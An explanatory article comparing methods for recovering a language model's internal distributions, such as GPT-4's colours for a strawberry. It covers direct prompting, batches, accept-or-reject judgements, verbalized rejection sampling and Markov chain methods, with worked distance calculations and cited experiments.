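# Recovering a language model's internal distributions: direct prompting, acceptance judgements and chain-based sampling compared

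## What does it mean to recover a distribution from a language model?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of an answer, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore produce many different answers, some more probable than others. Recovering a distribution means using the model's behaviour to estimate how probable each answer is, or to estimate a closely related distribution. Cognitive psychologists have faced the same problem with people for decades, since people cannot simply recite the contents of their mental categories, and most of the methods for language models come from psychologists' earlier experiments.

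In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) studied the colours of everyday objects, including a strawberry, using OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of human participants. Their experiment describes a colour with three numbers: hue, an angle from 0 to 360 around the colour wheel (red at 0, green at 120, blue at 240, red again at 360); saturation, from 0 for grey to 100 for the most vivid version; and lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The distribution to recover is p(x|c), the probability of a colour x given a concept c, here "strawberry". It assigns a share to every colour, about 3.7 million of them in whole numbers, and the shares add up to 1. One would expect vivid reds of middling lightness to take most of the total, the pale green of unripe fruit a little, and blue next to nothing, but the model's shares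 may differ.

Zhu and colleagues call this distribution the model's representation of the colour. In this sense, "representation" describes only the model's behaviour. The word has a different meaning in activation probing, where researchers train a small classifier on the activity of a network's artificial neurons to test whether that activity encodes some property. Such a test shows what a model can represent, not what it expects, as Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) argue in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*.

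### Answers, tokens and temperature

Suppose GPT-4 answers the strawberry question with hue 350, saturation 80, lightness 50. That answer could come from a model that would give the same code 99 times in 100, or from one whose answers would vary across every shade of red. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the main city of France, where the answer "Paris" doesn't show what probability the model puts on Marseille and Toulouse. Seeing the spread takes repeated queries, where a query is a call to the model that returns one answer.

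A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, the fragments of text it produces one at a time. A colour code takes several tokens, so its probability is that of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Several texts can also state the same colour, for instance with or without percent signs. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, therefore define the probability of an outcome as the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that state it. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, its answer distribution is an average over all the reasoning it might have written. In *Dist2ill* (2025), estimating this distribution from a single reasoning trace gave Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, a calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) of 82 percentage points, compared with 25 for a hundred traces.

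Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before a token is sampled. The model gives each token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as T grows, all tokens become closer to equally likely. Temperature cannot change the order of the tokens' probabilities. Arabi and colleagues told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, and the model put 0.678 on heads. If tails has the remaining probability, no temperature can bring heads below one half.

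Even when a model ranks the options in the right order, the gap between their scores may be too wide. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of more than 14 between the top two scores in GPT-4o, which means odds of over a million to one at a temperature of 1. A 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allowed a maximum of 2.

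The same experiments show that the phrase "the model's distribution" is ambiguous. When GPT-4o was told to draw from a 70/30 distribution, it returned the likelier option in all 200 calls, but when told to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. The prompt had already stated those figures, so the description may be little more than copying. Still, the two requests produce different distributions from the same model, so p(x|c) is well defined only once we specify the question.

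### Working from text alone

A researcher who can read a model's token probabilities needs only one query to get the exact probability that it answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question. Estimating that probability from a hundred repeated answers leaves a standard error of up to five percentage points. Models with downloadable weights provide token probabilities, but many commercial models do not. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images, reports its probability-based measure only for open-source models and counts answers for the rest.

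Access has also become narrower. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as supporting neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Amazon's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives 1.0 as the only temperature that model accepts. Zhu and colleagues were still able to choose a temperature of 1.0 for GPT-4. With these newer models, an experimenter has little more than the text of the answers, which is enough for behavioural methods. These methods would still be useful with full access, because looking up 3.7 million colours one by one is impractical.

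### Static and adaptive methods

Zhu and colleagues sort the methods by whether earlier answers influence later questions. In static methods, such as direct prompting and direct sampling, they don't. *Direct prompting* asks the model for a colour that matches a strawberry, or for a description of the whole distribution. *Direct sampling* draws random colours, asks the model whether each one matches a strawberry, and keeps those it accepts.

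An adaptive method builds each question from the previous answer, so the answers form a Markov chain, a sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. Under suitable conditions the states converge to a stationary distribution, and the method is designed so that this distribution is p(x|c). In a *pairwise chain*, the model chooses between the current colour and a proposed one, and the winner becomes the next state. This works if the model chooses each colour in proportion to its probability (the Barker rule). *Gibbs sampling* changes one feature at a time. For example, the prompt fixes hue and saturation, and the model supplies the lightness. *Iterated in-context learning* uses the model's last estimate to generate the data for its next one. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapted this method from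 experiments on people. In one example, GPT-4 predicts a man's lifespan from his age, and the next prompt gives a random age below that prediction.

These methods may not all recover the same distribution. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, point out that a model's answers about one feature given the others need not fit any single joint distribution. For a strawberry's colour, the lightness the model favours for a given hue and the hue it favours for a given lightness may imply different joint distributions. A Gibbs chain built on such answers still converges, provided every value keeps some probability, but to a compromise among them.

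### What to compare the result with

Human data is the most familiar reference distribution. For the strawberry, Zhu and colleagues took colours from a 2020 experiment by Harrison and colleagues, in which participants moved a slider for one colour dimension at a time and the experimenters passed on the average of five people's settings. The average of five independent settings has a standard deviation about 2.2 times smaller than that of a single setting, so the human reference also depends on how the data was collected. Jang and colleagues used published Pew Research Center survey results as their reference.

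A distribution stated in the prompt, like the biased coin's, has the advantage of being known exactly. It tests whether a model can draw from a distribution on request, but it doesn't show what the model associates with strawberries.

Researchers can also compare a recovered distribution with the model's behaviour on other tasks. Zhu and Griffiths tested whether the expectations about causes and effects they had recovered from GPT-4 helped to predict its answers to separate causal questions. These expectations mostly predicted the answers slightly better than a flat distribution did. Kirchhof and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and used them to judge the model's single-string summary of the answers it might give. Even reasoning models wrote poor summaries unless they first sampled answers and then summarised those. Cherep and colleagues compared chains of pairwise choices between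 images with the same models' explicit ratings of images. The ratings gave flatter distributions, but this difference does not show which method represents the model more accurately.

A method can produce a distribution close to people's without accurately recovering the model's own. The distance between a recovered distribution and a human one combines the method's error with the real difference between the model and people, and the two can cancel. If a model's strawberries were somewhat orange, a faithful method would score badly against human data and a method biased towards red would score well. In the GPT-4 colour comparison, the pairwise chain came closest to people overall. This is evidence that its results resemble human ones, but it is evidence of accurate recovery only if we assume that GPT-4's own colour distributions are similar to people's.

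Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, describe a case where that kind of assumption fails. Zhu and Griffiths had run a chain in which GPT-4 received the result of ten coin flips, predicted the number of heads in a hundred more, and then received ten new flips simulated at the predicted rate. The predicted rates clustered near 0 and 1, as they do with people. Cui and Yu show that a responder with no expectations about coins, one that always turns seven heads in ten into seventy in a hundred, produces the same pattern. The simulated flips drift by chance until they come up all heads or all tails, and the chain then stays there. In their tests, GPT-4o-mini behaved much like this responder, so the clustering carries no information about the model's expectations.

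### Measuring distance and cost

The arithmetic here uses two distributions from Jang and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o 200 times to draw from a target distribution p with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. They reported that its answers followed a distribution q with proportions 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. These rounded figures add up to 1.01, so the table uses counts of 196, 3 and 1, which round to the same values.

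| Outcome | p | q | \|p − q\| | √(p·q) | p·ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.980 | 0.480 | 0.70 | −0.34 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.285 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ|p(x) − q(x)|, which is 0.48 here. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of outcomes under p and q. In this example that set is A alone, with probabilities 0.98 and 0.50.

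The squared Hellinger distance is ½ Σ(√p(x) − √q(x))², which equals 1 − Σ√(p(x)q(x)). It also runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.20 for this pair. Some authors take the square root, which would be 0.45 here. Zhu and colleagues write "Hellinger distance", but their formula is the squared one.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ p(x)·ln(p(x)/q(x)), which is 1.30 here. Swapping p and q changes it to 0.60, so the direction has to be stated. It also has no upper limit. If the only C among the 200 answers had been a B, the divergence from p to q would be infinite, while total variation would still be 0.48. This makes Kullback–Leibler divergence awkward for small samples.

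Even a perfect sampler would score above zero on a finite sample. Two hundred draws taken directly from this target give an average total variation of about 0.04, and this figure grows with the number of outcomes. Arabi and colleagues subtract this baseline and report the excess. All three formulas also ignore how similar outcomes are to each other, which is a problem for colours. Zhu and colleagues first divide the colour space into 1,800 boxes, and a near miss into the neighbouring box then counts as much as a miss from red to blue.

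The methods can be compared by distance to the reference and by the number of queries used. Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 queries per object for each of their sampling methods, in four runs of 500, and Cherep and colleagues used 20,000 for each pairing of a model with a concept. Queries are a fairer unit than samples because direct sampling uses a query for every colour the model rejects, and a chain uses one for every step at which the model keeps its current colour.

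## What does one learn by asking the model for an answer directly?

The simplest way to find out what colour GPT-4 associates with a strawberry is to ask it. Zhu and colleagues told the model it was taking part in a colour judgement task and asked for a single hue, saturation and lightness code to "match the given object as well as possible". They told it to answer even if the colour or the object seemed unusual, limited the reply to three numbers, and then named the object. They ran this prompt 500 times for each object.

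A respondent asked to match a colour "as well as possible" should give the best match. If it followed the instruction exactly, it would return the same colour, the peak of p(x|c), all 500 times. If it were instead asked for a random pick from all the colours a strawberry might have, it should draw from the distribution. Direct prompting includes both requests and several others, which differ in the resources they need and in what they would recover.

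| Form | Queries | What an ideal respondent would give |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | The most probable item or a single draw, depending on the wording |
| The same prompt in N separate calls | N | The most probable item N times, or N independent draws |
| A batch of N samples in one reply | 1 | N independent draws |
| A description in words or numbers | 1 | The whole distribution, as finely as the format allows |
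| Token probabilities | 1 if each outcome is one token | The exact probability of each outcome |

Separate calls require many queries when rare outcomes matter. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 independent draws. A batch takes one query, though the model still has to generate every value in it. A description is short for a survey question with five options, but listing the shares of 1,800 boxes of colour is impractical, so for a strawberry the researcher has to use a summary, such as an average and a spread for each dimension. Token probabilities suit answers like "A" or "B" better than colour codes.

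### Why repeated answers bunch together

Real models depart from the ideal most clearly when each answer comes from a separate call. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, making 100 calls for each value of p. With p at 0.45, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of calls. The share of 1s stayed near zero for targets below one half and jumped to nearly 100% above it. All eight models tested showed the same jump, and raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 made almost no difference. When the digits were replaced with words and the target was 50%, Gemini chose "sun" far more often than "moon". At 49% it never chose "sun", even when that word was listed first.

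Models also gave near-constant answers in a test with three outcomes, but not always the most likely outcome. Yang and Zhang fixed the target for "1" at 40%, varied the target for "2" from 0 to 60%, and assigned the rest to "0". When "1" was the most likely outcome, all five models in this test gave it almost every time. When the target for "2" was 10%, "0" was the most likely outcome at 50%, but its share of the answers ranged from none to all depending on the model. Repeated calls can therefore fail to recover even the most likely outcome of a distribution stated in the prompt.

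Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found similar distortions when no outcome should be favoured. They asked models from the Gemini and Qwen3 families for one value at a time from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution, making 1,024 separate calls for each distribution. The answers failed every test of fit they report for these calls. Some of the bias was towards particular values, such as 7 and 42, and some depended on an option's position in the list. Asked to choose evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire", a model preferred "up". When the list became "up, down, left, right, fire", it preferred "left" and "right", which had moved to the middle.

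The targets in these prompts are artificial, but the same thing happens when the model has to work out the distribution for itself. Yang and Zhang told five models that a fragment of genetic sequence matched two genes equally well, and that 1,000 earlier fragments had been assigned to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. All five reasoned correctly that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but then answered "B" almost every time.

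Describing a distribution and drawing from it require different token probabilities. To describe a 70/30 split, a model only has to make "70" and "30" its most probable output, and can do so with near certainty, but to draw from the split it has to give one token a probability of 0.70 and the other 0.30. Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make drawing from a distribution harder. Jang and colleagues point out that if a reward scores each answer on its own, a model gets the highest reward by repeating the best answer.

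Measurements by Jang and colleagues support part of this explanation. They tested three open models on five stated targets, before and after instruction tuning. With tuning, the average total variation from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models saw three worked examples and the tuned ones none, which might account for some of the gap. But when Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added the tuning to Qwen's base weights in steps, the error still rose from 0.198 to 0.459. Rewards cannot be the whole cause, since Mistral's developers say they tuned it to imitate example answers, with no reward stage. Gu and colleagues found the same contrast in the token probabilities for a random digit. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave no digit more than 14%, while the post-trained version gave one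 digit 66% and another 31%.

Asking the model to reason step by step does not help much. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For a 70/30 target, any number below 0.70 meant A. In 200 runs the model made the conversion correctly every time, but its "random" numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. The weak point is generating the random number. When Gu and colleagues put a genuine random number in the prompt, Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more converted it into uniform and bell-shaped samples that passed the tests.

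### Batches are closer to descriptions than to draws

Requesting many samples in a single reply can bring their overall shares much closer to the target, but the values depend on one another. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 values at once, the shares sometimes came reasonably close for uniform targets, but the samples still failed to match bell-shaped ones. In one batch from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the digits repeated in a cycle of ten, and across many batches the opening values did not follow the target. Models also lose count. The batch prompt in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) states that a reply is invalid if it is even one number short.

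Yang and Zhang measured how this dependence distorts the variation between batches. They tested five models at two target probabilities of a 1, 0.15 and 0.45, with 1,000 runs for each combination and ten answers per call. Ten independent draws at 0.15 would contain no 1s in about 20% of runs and three or more in about 18%. Most models returned exactly one 1 in the great majority of runs, and Qwen 3 returned none in 98.8% of them. In a related test with Gemini, the first of the ten answers still followed the step described above, and the later answers made up most of the difference from the target.

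That pattern suggests that the model is writing a list with the right proportions. Jang and colleagues checked this by requesting ten separate lists of 20 samples for each target. Independent draws would put the outcomes in a different order each time, but the order was almost identical across lists, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. Accuracy also depended on the length of the list. In a separate run with GPT-4o, lists of one item missed the four targets by 0.30 to 0.60 in total variation, and lists of 20 by at most 0.08.

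A batch of this kind describes the distribution in another format, and a list of 20 can show probabilities only in steps of one in twenty. Ten such batches amount to one list copied ten times, so a researcher who treated them as 200 independent draws would greatly overstate the precision of the result. The evidence comes from small sets of outcomes whose probabilities are given in the prompt. A batch of strawberry colours might vary more from call to call, but its values might still not be independent.

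### Described and sampled distributions compared

The first systematic comparison, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024), predates most of these experiments. It asked five models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women had answered questions about politics, values and books. Each model gave its estimate both as percentages and as a string of 30 simulated answers, and for three of the models the researchers also read off the token probabilities. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.23 for percentages, 0.28 for strings and 0.55 for token probabilities. A guess that all options were equally popular would have scored 0.36, better than the token probabilities. Thirty answers drawn at random from the human distribution would have scored about 0.12, so part of the strings' disadvantage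 comes from their short length.

Meister and colleagues called the difference between the first two scores the knowledge-to-simulation gap. It ranged from a 9% increase in error for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Adjusting the temperature lowered the error of GPT-4's token probabilities to 0.27 but barely helped Llama 3. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that chat models similarly put too much probability on a few of the valid tokens.

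The gap widens when each answer comes from a separate call. Jang and colleagues took 100 Pew survey questions and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, each described by a one-sentence demographic profile. The pooled answers differed from the survey results by 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the researchers asked once for the percentages. Using profiles of people who had answered the question did not improve the pooled result. Answers to the same prompt also varied little. When the researchers ran a sample of the prompts 50 times each, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question pairs. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's direct estimates were worst, those estimates were off by 0.34 and the pooled answers by 0.49.

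Jang and colleagues repeated their tests of stated targets on five more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found the same difference between lists and separate calls. Lists of 20 came within 0.05 of the target in all 25 combinations of model and target, while separate calls missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of them.

Small models can also fail at describing distributions. Arabi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could name the type of distribution and its parameters for at least 90% of the targets in five of six families, but when it had to list the probabilities of individual outcomes, the median error of its lists was 0.71. They then trained the model to sample, rewarding answers it gave too rarely and penalising those it gave too often. On most of the distributions used in training, this removed 79% of the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show.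 Such training is useful for simulating a survey but not for studying the original model, because it changes the probabilities one wants to measure.

The survey scores measure how closely the model's answers match people's. Pew publishes its survey results, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of them. Asking what percentage of Americans chose each option is also asking a factual question, which a model could answer well regardless of which option it would choose itself.

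Jang and colleagues found a link between a model's descriptions and its own answers. They varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the profile from call to call. With Qwen3-8B, this cut the total variation distance between the pooled answers and the model's own description from 0.51 to 0.29. The new answers were closer to the description than to a flat distribution, so the changes to the prompt had not spread them out evenly. A gap of 0.29 is still large, so the description would be a poor guide to the answers.

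### Is a stated prior the one the model uses?

A prior is the distribution someone holds before seeing any data, and a posterior is the updated distribution afterwards. If a language model's stated prior were the one it used, its predictions should reflect that prior, and new data should shift them as Bayes' rule requires. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) tested both expectations on medical prediction tasks that use linear models, which make predictions by adding up weighted features of a patient, such as age or blood pressure.

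The stated prior comes from asking the language model to guess an average and a standard deviation for each weight. The task has 100 wordings, which pair ten versions of one part of the prompt with ten versions of another. The replies form a mixture of 100 bell curves, which also captures how much the reply depends on phrasing.

Researchers have to infer the prior a model uses from its behaviour. Capstick and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to predict outcomes as a linear model would for 25 invented patients with random feature values, and gave it no real examples. They then used maximum likelihood estimation to find the weights that best fitted the 25 predictions, and treated those weights as one draw from the prior. Five repetitions for each of the 100 wordings gave 500 draws. To draw from the posterior, they added real patients with known outcomes to the prompt and repeated the procedure.

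The stated and inferred priors differed on all five medical tasks. On the energy statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1, the difference ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The inferred priors often centred near zero, which would mean the features had little effect on the predictions. Capstick and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo had relevant knowledge but failed to use it when making predictions. They also raise the possibility that the stated prior misrepresents the model's knowledge, which the comparison alone cannot rule out.

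For the second test, they calculated the posterior that Bayes' rule would produce from the inferred prior and compared it with the one inferred from the model's predictions. The two agreed for diabetes but not for heart disease. For breast cancer and thyroid disease, the predictions stopped resembling those of a linear model once the prompt contained real patients, so the inferred weights meant little. They did not run the test on infections because they could not put private patient data in the prompt.

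The method depends on the model behaving as the prompt specifies, and GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models. The stated priors were still useful in the infection study, where an ordinary statistical model that started from them needed over six months less data collection to reach good accuracy than one that started from an uninformative prior. So a stated prior can be informative about the world even when it is not the prior behind the model's predictions.

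### When asking is enough

Direct prompting makes most sense when the researcher wants only the most typical item. For strawberry, the most common colour in GPT-4's answers was 5.1 units from the most common human one, compared with 4.7 for the best of the four methods that Zhu and colleagues compared. For eggshell, the figures were 3.7 and 3.6. For lemon, however, they were 13.5 and 3.2, so the methods disagree about GPT-4's typical lemon colour, whichever is right.

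The same answers matched the full distributions of human colours poorly. Their squared Hellinger distance from the human colours was 0.80 for strawberry, which was still the lowest of the four methods, and at least 0.98 for the other five objects. Narrow answers produce large distances even when they are well placed. If all 500 answers fell into a single box that held a share s of the human colours, the distance would be 1 − √s, so a box with 10% of the human colours would give 0.68 and a box with 4% would give 0.80.

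It is better to ask the model to describe the distribution in percentages when there are few possible outcomes and the question is how a population would answer. If a simulation needs individual draws, ordinary software can sample them from those percentages, as Meister and colleagues recommend. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) instead has the model do the sampling, and reduces the bias in the model's coin flips by having it accept or reject proposed flips.

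Even for a single typical item, it is worth changing the wording and the order of any options before trusting the answer. A model may give the same reply to one prompt a hundred times only because of where that option appears in the list.

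## What do accept-or-reject judgements recover, and at what cost?

A model that cannot spread its own answers over a distribution may still be able to judge a colour that someone else supplies. Direct sampling relies on this ability. A computer program provides the variety, and the model only says yes or no. In the version that Zhu and colleagues ran with GPT-4, each query had four steps:

1. A program picks a hue, a saturation and a lightness at random, so that every colour is equally likely.
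2. The prompt gives GPT-4 the colour and the object, as in "Does the color [300, 97, 48] match the following object: strawberry?" (This one is a vivid magenta.)
3. GPT-4 answers yes or no.
4. The program keeps the colour after a yes and discards it after a no.

They treated the colours kept in each run of 500 queries as draws from p(x|c).

### What distribution do the kept colours follow?

Let p(x) be the probability that the program proposes colour x, and P(yes|x,c) the probability that the model accepts it. Both events have to happen for x to enter the kept set, so we multiply the two probabilities and divide by the total over all colours:

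P(x | kept) = p(x)·P(yes|x,c) / Σ p(x′)·P(yes|x′,c)

When the proposals are uniform, p(x) cancels, so a colour that the model accepts 80% of the time turns up four times as often as one it accepts 20% of the time. The resulting distribution equals p(x|c) only if the acceptance probability is proportional to p(x|c). For example, a colour that is twice as probable given c must also be accepted twice as often.

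The strawberry prompt doesn't call for that. A sensible respondent might say yes to any colour a strawberry could have, however unusual. Another might say yes with the probability that an object of this colour is a strawberry. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to p(x|c) divided by how common the colour is among all objects. A red that strawberries share with bricks and buses would then be accepted less often than a red that is equally common among strawberries but rare elsewhere.

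Suppose a model's internal distribution for strawberry colour is 60% deep red, 30% bright red and 10% orange-red, and these three regions of colour space are the same size. If the model always accepts colours from all three regions and always rejects everything else, a third of the kept colours will come from each region. The total variation distance from the internal distribution is 0.27, and more queries won't reduce it. The kept colours show the range the model accepts for strawberries, but not which colours are typical and which are borderline.

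Some models do answer this consistently. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, had Llama 3.3 70B read sentences containing "even" or "only" and rate a person's ability from 1 to 5. They ran each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1. The model answered 5 every time for the "only" sentences, while people averaged 4.31. On a subset of the sentences, the ratings were highly stable across temperatures from 0 to 2.

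Other judgements vary more. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which studies models as graders, reports that repeated verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini flipped 13% to 14% of the time at a temperature of 1. But variation is useful for direct sampling only if the share of yes answers rises with the colour's probability, because flips unrelated to typicality just add noise.

A model may also favour one answer regardless of the item. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a loss, given the ordinary meaning of a word such as "landscaping". Six models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of them gave it to all 138. In direct sampling, a model that always says yes reproduces the researcher's uniform distribution, and one that always says no produces no samples.

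GPT-4 did better on this test. Its answers split 77 to 61, and its token probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people said yes, so its judgements were somewhat graded. But it gave the same judgement under all nine wordings of the question in only five scenarios. Ministral-8B's probabilities stayed between about 0.2 and 0.6, so the most acceptable item would appear only about three times as often as the least acceptable one.

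### How many queries does one kept item take?

A query produces a kept item with probability ā = Σ p(x)·P(yes|x,c), which is the average acceptance probability and the denominator of the formula above. The expected number of queries per kept item, E, includes the first query and, if that item is rejected (probability 1 − ā), another E queries on average. So E = 1 + (1 − ā)E, which gives E = 1/ā.

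If "strawberry" covers 2% of colour space and the model accepts exactly those colours, direct sampling keeps about one colour per 50 queries, or ten in a run of 500. The 2% region would cover 36 of the 1,800 boxes that Zhu and colleagues used. Ten colours drawn uniformly at random from 36 boxes have an average squared Hellinger distance of 0.51 from the distribution they were drawn from. Small samples may therefore explain part of the large distances between direct sampling and human colours, which ranged from 0.87 to 1.00.

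Wrong acceptances also distort the sample more when the concept is small. If the model accepts every proposal in the 2% region and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, correct acceptances make up 2% of all proposals and wrong ones 0.98%. About a third of the accepted colours are then wrong, even though the model judged 99% of the proposals correctly.

The number of queries needed per kept item multiplies with each added feature. Suppose items have ten independent features and the model accepts an item only if all ten are in range. If each feature is acceptable over half its range, ā is (1/2)¹⁰ and a kept item takes 1,024 queries on average. If each is acceptable over a fifth, it takes 5¹⁰, or about 10 million. Cherep and colleagues worked with images that had ten adjustable features. Their budget of 20,000 queries per model and concept would give about 20 kept images in the first case and a 0.2%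 chance of getting any in the second.

A researcher can save queries by proposing only plausible items. Drawing strawberry colours from the reddest sixth of the colour wheel might reduce the number of queries from 50 to about eight, but the green of unripe fruit could never appear. It is safer to propose reds more often without excluding any colour, then correct for the preference by weighting each accepted colour by 1/p(x), where p(x) is the probability of proposing it.

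Ratings avoid discarding items. Cherep and colleagues used them as a baseline, with the model scoring one image at a time from 1 to 10 and the scores serving as weights. If the weights are proportional to the scores, the best image can count at most ten times as much as the worst, which may be one reason the ratings gave such flat distributions. To isolate each feature, the researchers varied it while holding the other nine fixed, so the ratings could not reveal a preference for particular combinations.

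### Rejection sampling with a known target

Statisticians use the same accept-or-reject step when they can calculate a target distribution P but cannot easily draw from it. They draw from a simpler proposal distribution Q, choose a number M large enough that P(x) ≤ M·Q(x) for every x, and accept each proposal x with probability P(x)/(M·Q(x)). The probability of proposing and accepting x is Q(x) · P(x)/(M·Q(x)) = P(x)/M, so the kept items follow P exactly. The average acceptance probability is 1/M, so each kept item takes M proposals on average.

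For example, suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the proposals come from a fair coin. The ratio P/Q is 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so the smallest M that works is 1.5. The sampler accepts every head and, on average, one tail in three. Out of 600 flips it keeps about 300 heads and 100 tails, so 75% of the accepted flips are heads, as in the target.

Under the same rule, a model would have to accept its most typical strawberry colour every time, and a colour half as probable half of the time, for direct sampling to be exact. This would usually take more judgements per accepted colour than the all-or-nothing answers above. If the most typical of the 1,800 boxes held 10% of the distribution, M would be 180, compared with 50 for a model that treats all acceptable colours alike.

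### Verbalized rejection sampling

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao and colleagues put this procedure into a prompt and called it verbalized rejection sampling. They wanted to narrow the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it, a gap that *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also describes for biased coins. The prompt states the target distribution in words, for example that the probability of a 1 is 0.75. It also states that the proposals come from a fair coin and gives the result of one flip, generated by ordinary code. The model writes out its reasoning, then answers T to accept the flip or F to reject it.

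Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 101 coins, with the probability of a 1 going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They described each coin in four ways, stating the probability of a 1, the probability of a 0, or both in either order. For each coin and phrasing, they made 100 separate calls for direct prompting and continued verbalized rejection sampling until the model had accepted 100 flips. Their score is the gap between the stated probability and the observed share of 1s, summed over all 101 coins. The table shows this score averaged over the four phrasings, and the last two columns divide it by 101 to give the average gap per coin.

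| Model | Summed error, direct prompting | Summed error, verbalized rejection sampling | Per coin, direct | Per coin, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.81 | 6.08 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 21.00 | 11.00 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeekV3 | 20.30 | 6.66 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 20.27 | 5.47 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The error fell for every model under every phrasing. The three larger models ended up at roughly twice the error of a perfect sampler, which would still score about 3.1 because 100 flips rarely match the target exactly. The method needed little extra computation, since M lies between 1 and 2 with fair-coin proposals, depending on the target.

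### Why can accepting be less biased than drawing?

The improvement is surprising, because accepting a flip one time in three is itself a biased coin toss, which these models do badly. They do better here partly because they have to randomise less often. One of the two outcomes always has an acceptance probability of 1, and the models made almost no errors on it. Only the other outcome, which comes up in half the proposals, requires a random decision.

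Errors in that decision also produce smaller errors in the resulting distribution. Suppose the target is 70% 1s and 30% 0s. The model should accept every 1, and accept a 0 with probability 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If it accepts 0s with probability 0.53 instead, their share of the kept flips is 0.53/1.53, or 0.35. An error of 0.10 in the acceptance probability therefore produces an error of 0.05 in the distribution. For small errors with a fair-coin proposal, the error is multiplied by the square of the larger target probability. This factor is about a quarter for nearly fair coins and close to 1 for coins that almost always land the same way, so for those coins the error barely shrinks.

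Xiao and colleagues show that if every acceptance probability is off by at most c, the total variation distance between the kept items and the target is at most Mc/(1 − Mc). Since M is at least 1, this bound is never below c, so it gives no reason to prefer rejection sampling to a direct draw that is off by c. They get a tighter bound by assuming that the model makes no errors when it should always accept. The distance is then at most Q̂Mc/(1 − Q̂Mc), where Q̂ is the probability of proposing the other outcome.

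The new bound is below c whenever c < 1/(Q̂M) − 1. With a fair-coin proposal, Q̂M equals the larger of the two target probabilities, so the condition holds for errors of up to 0.43 for a 70/30 coin, but only 0.11 for a 90/10 coin. Most of Llama's errors under direct prompting fell within these limits. However, the comparison assumes that the model's largest error is the same size whether it is naming an outcome or accepting one, even though the two prompts are quite different.

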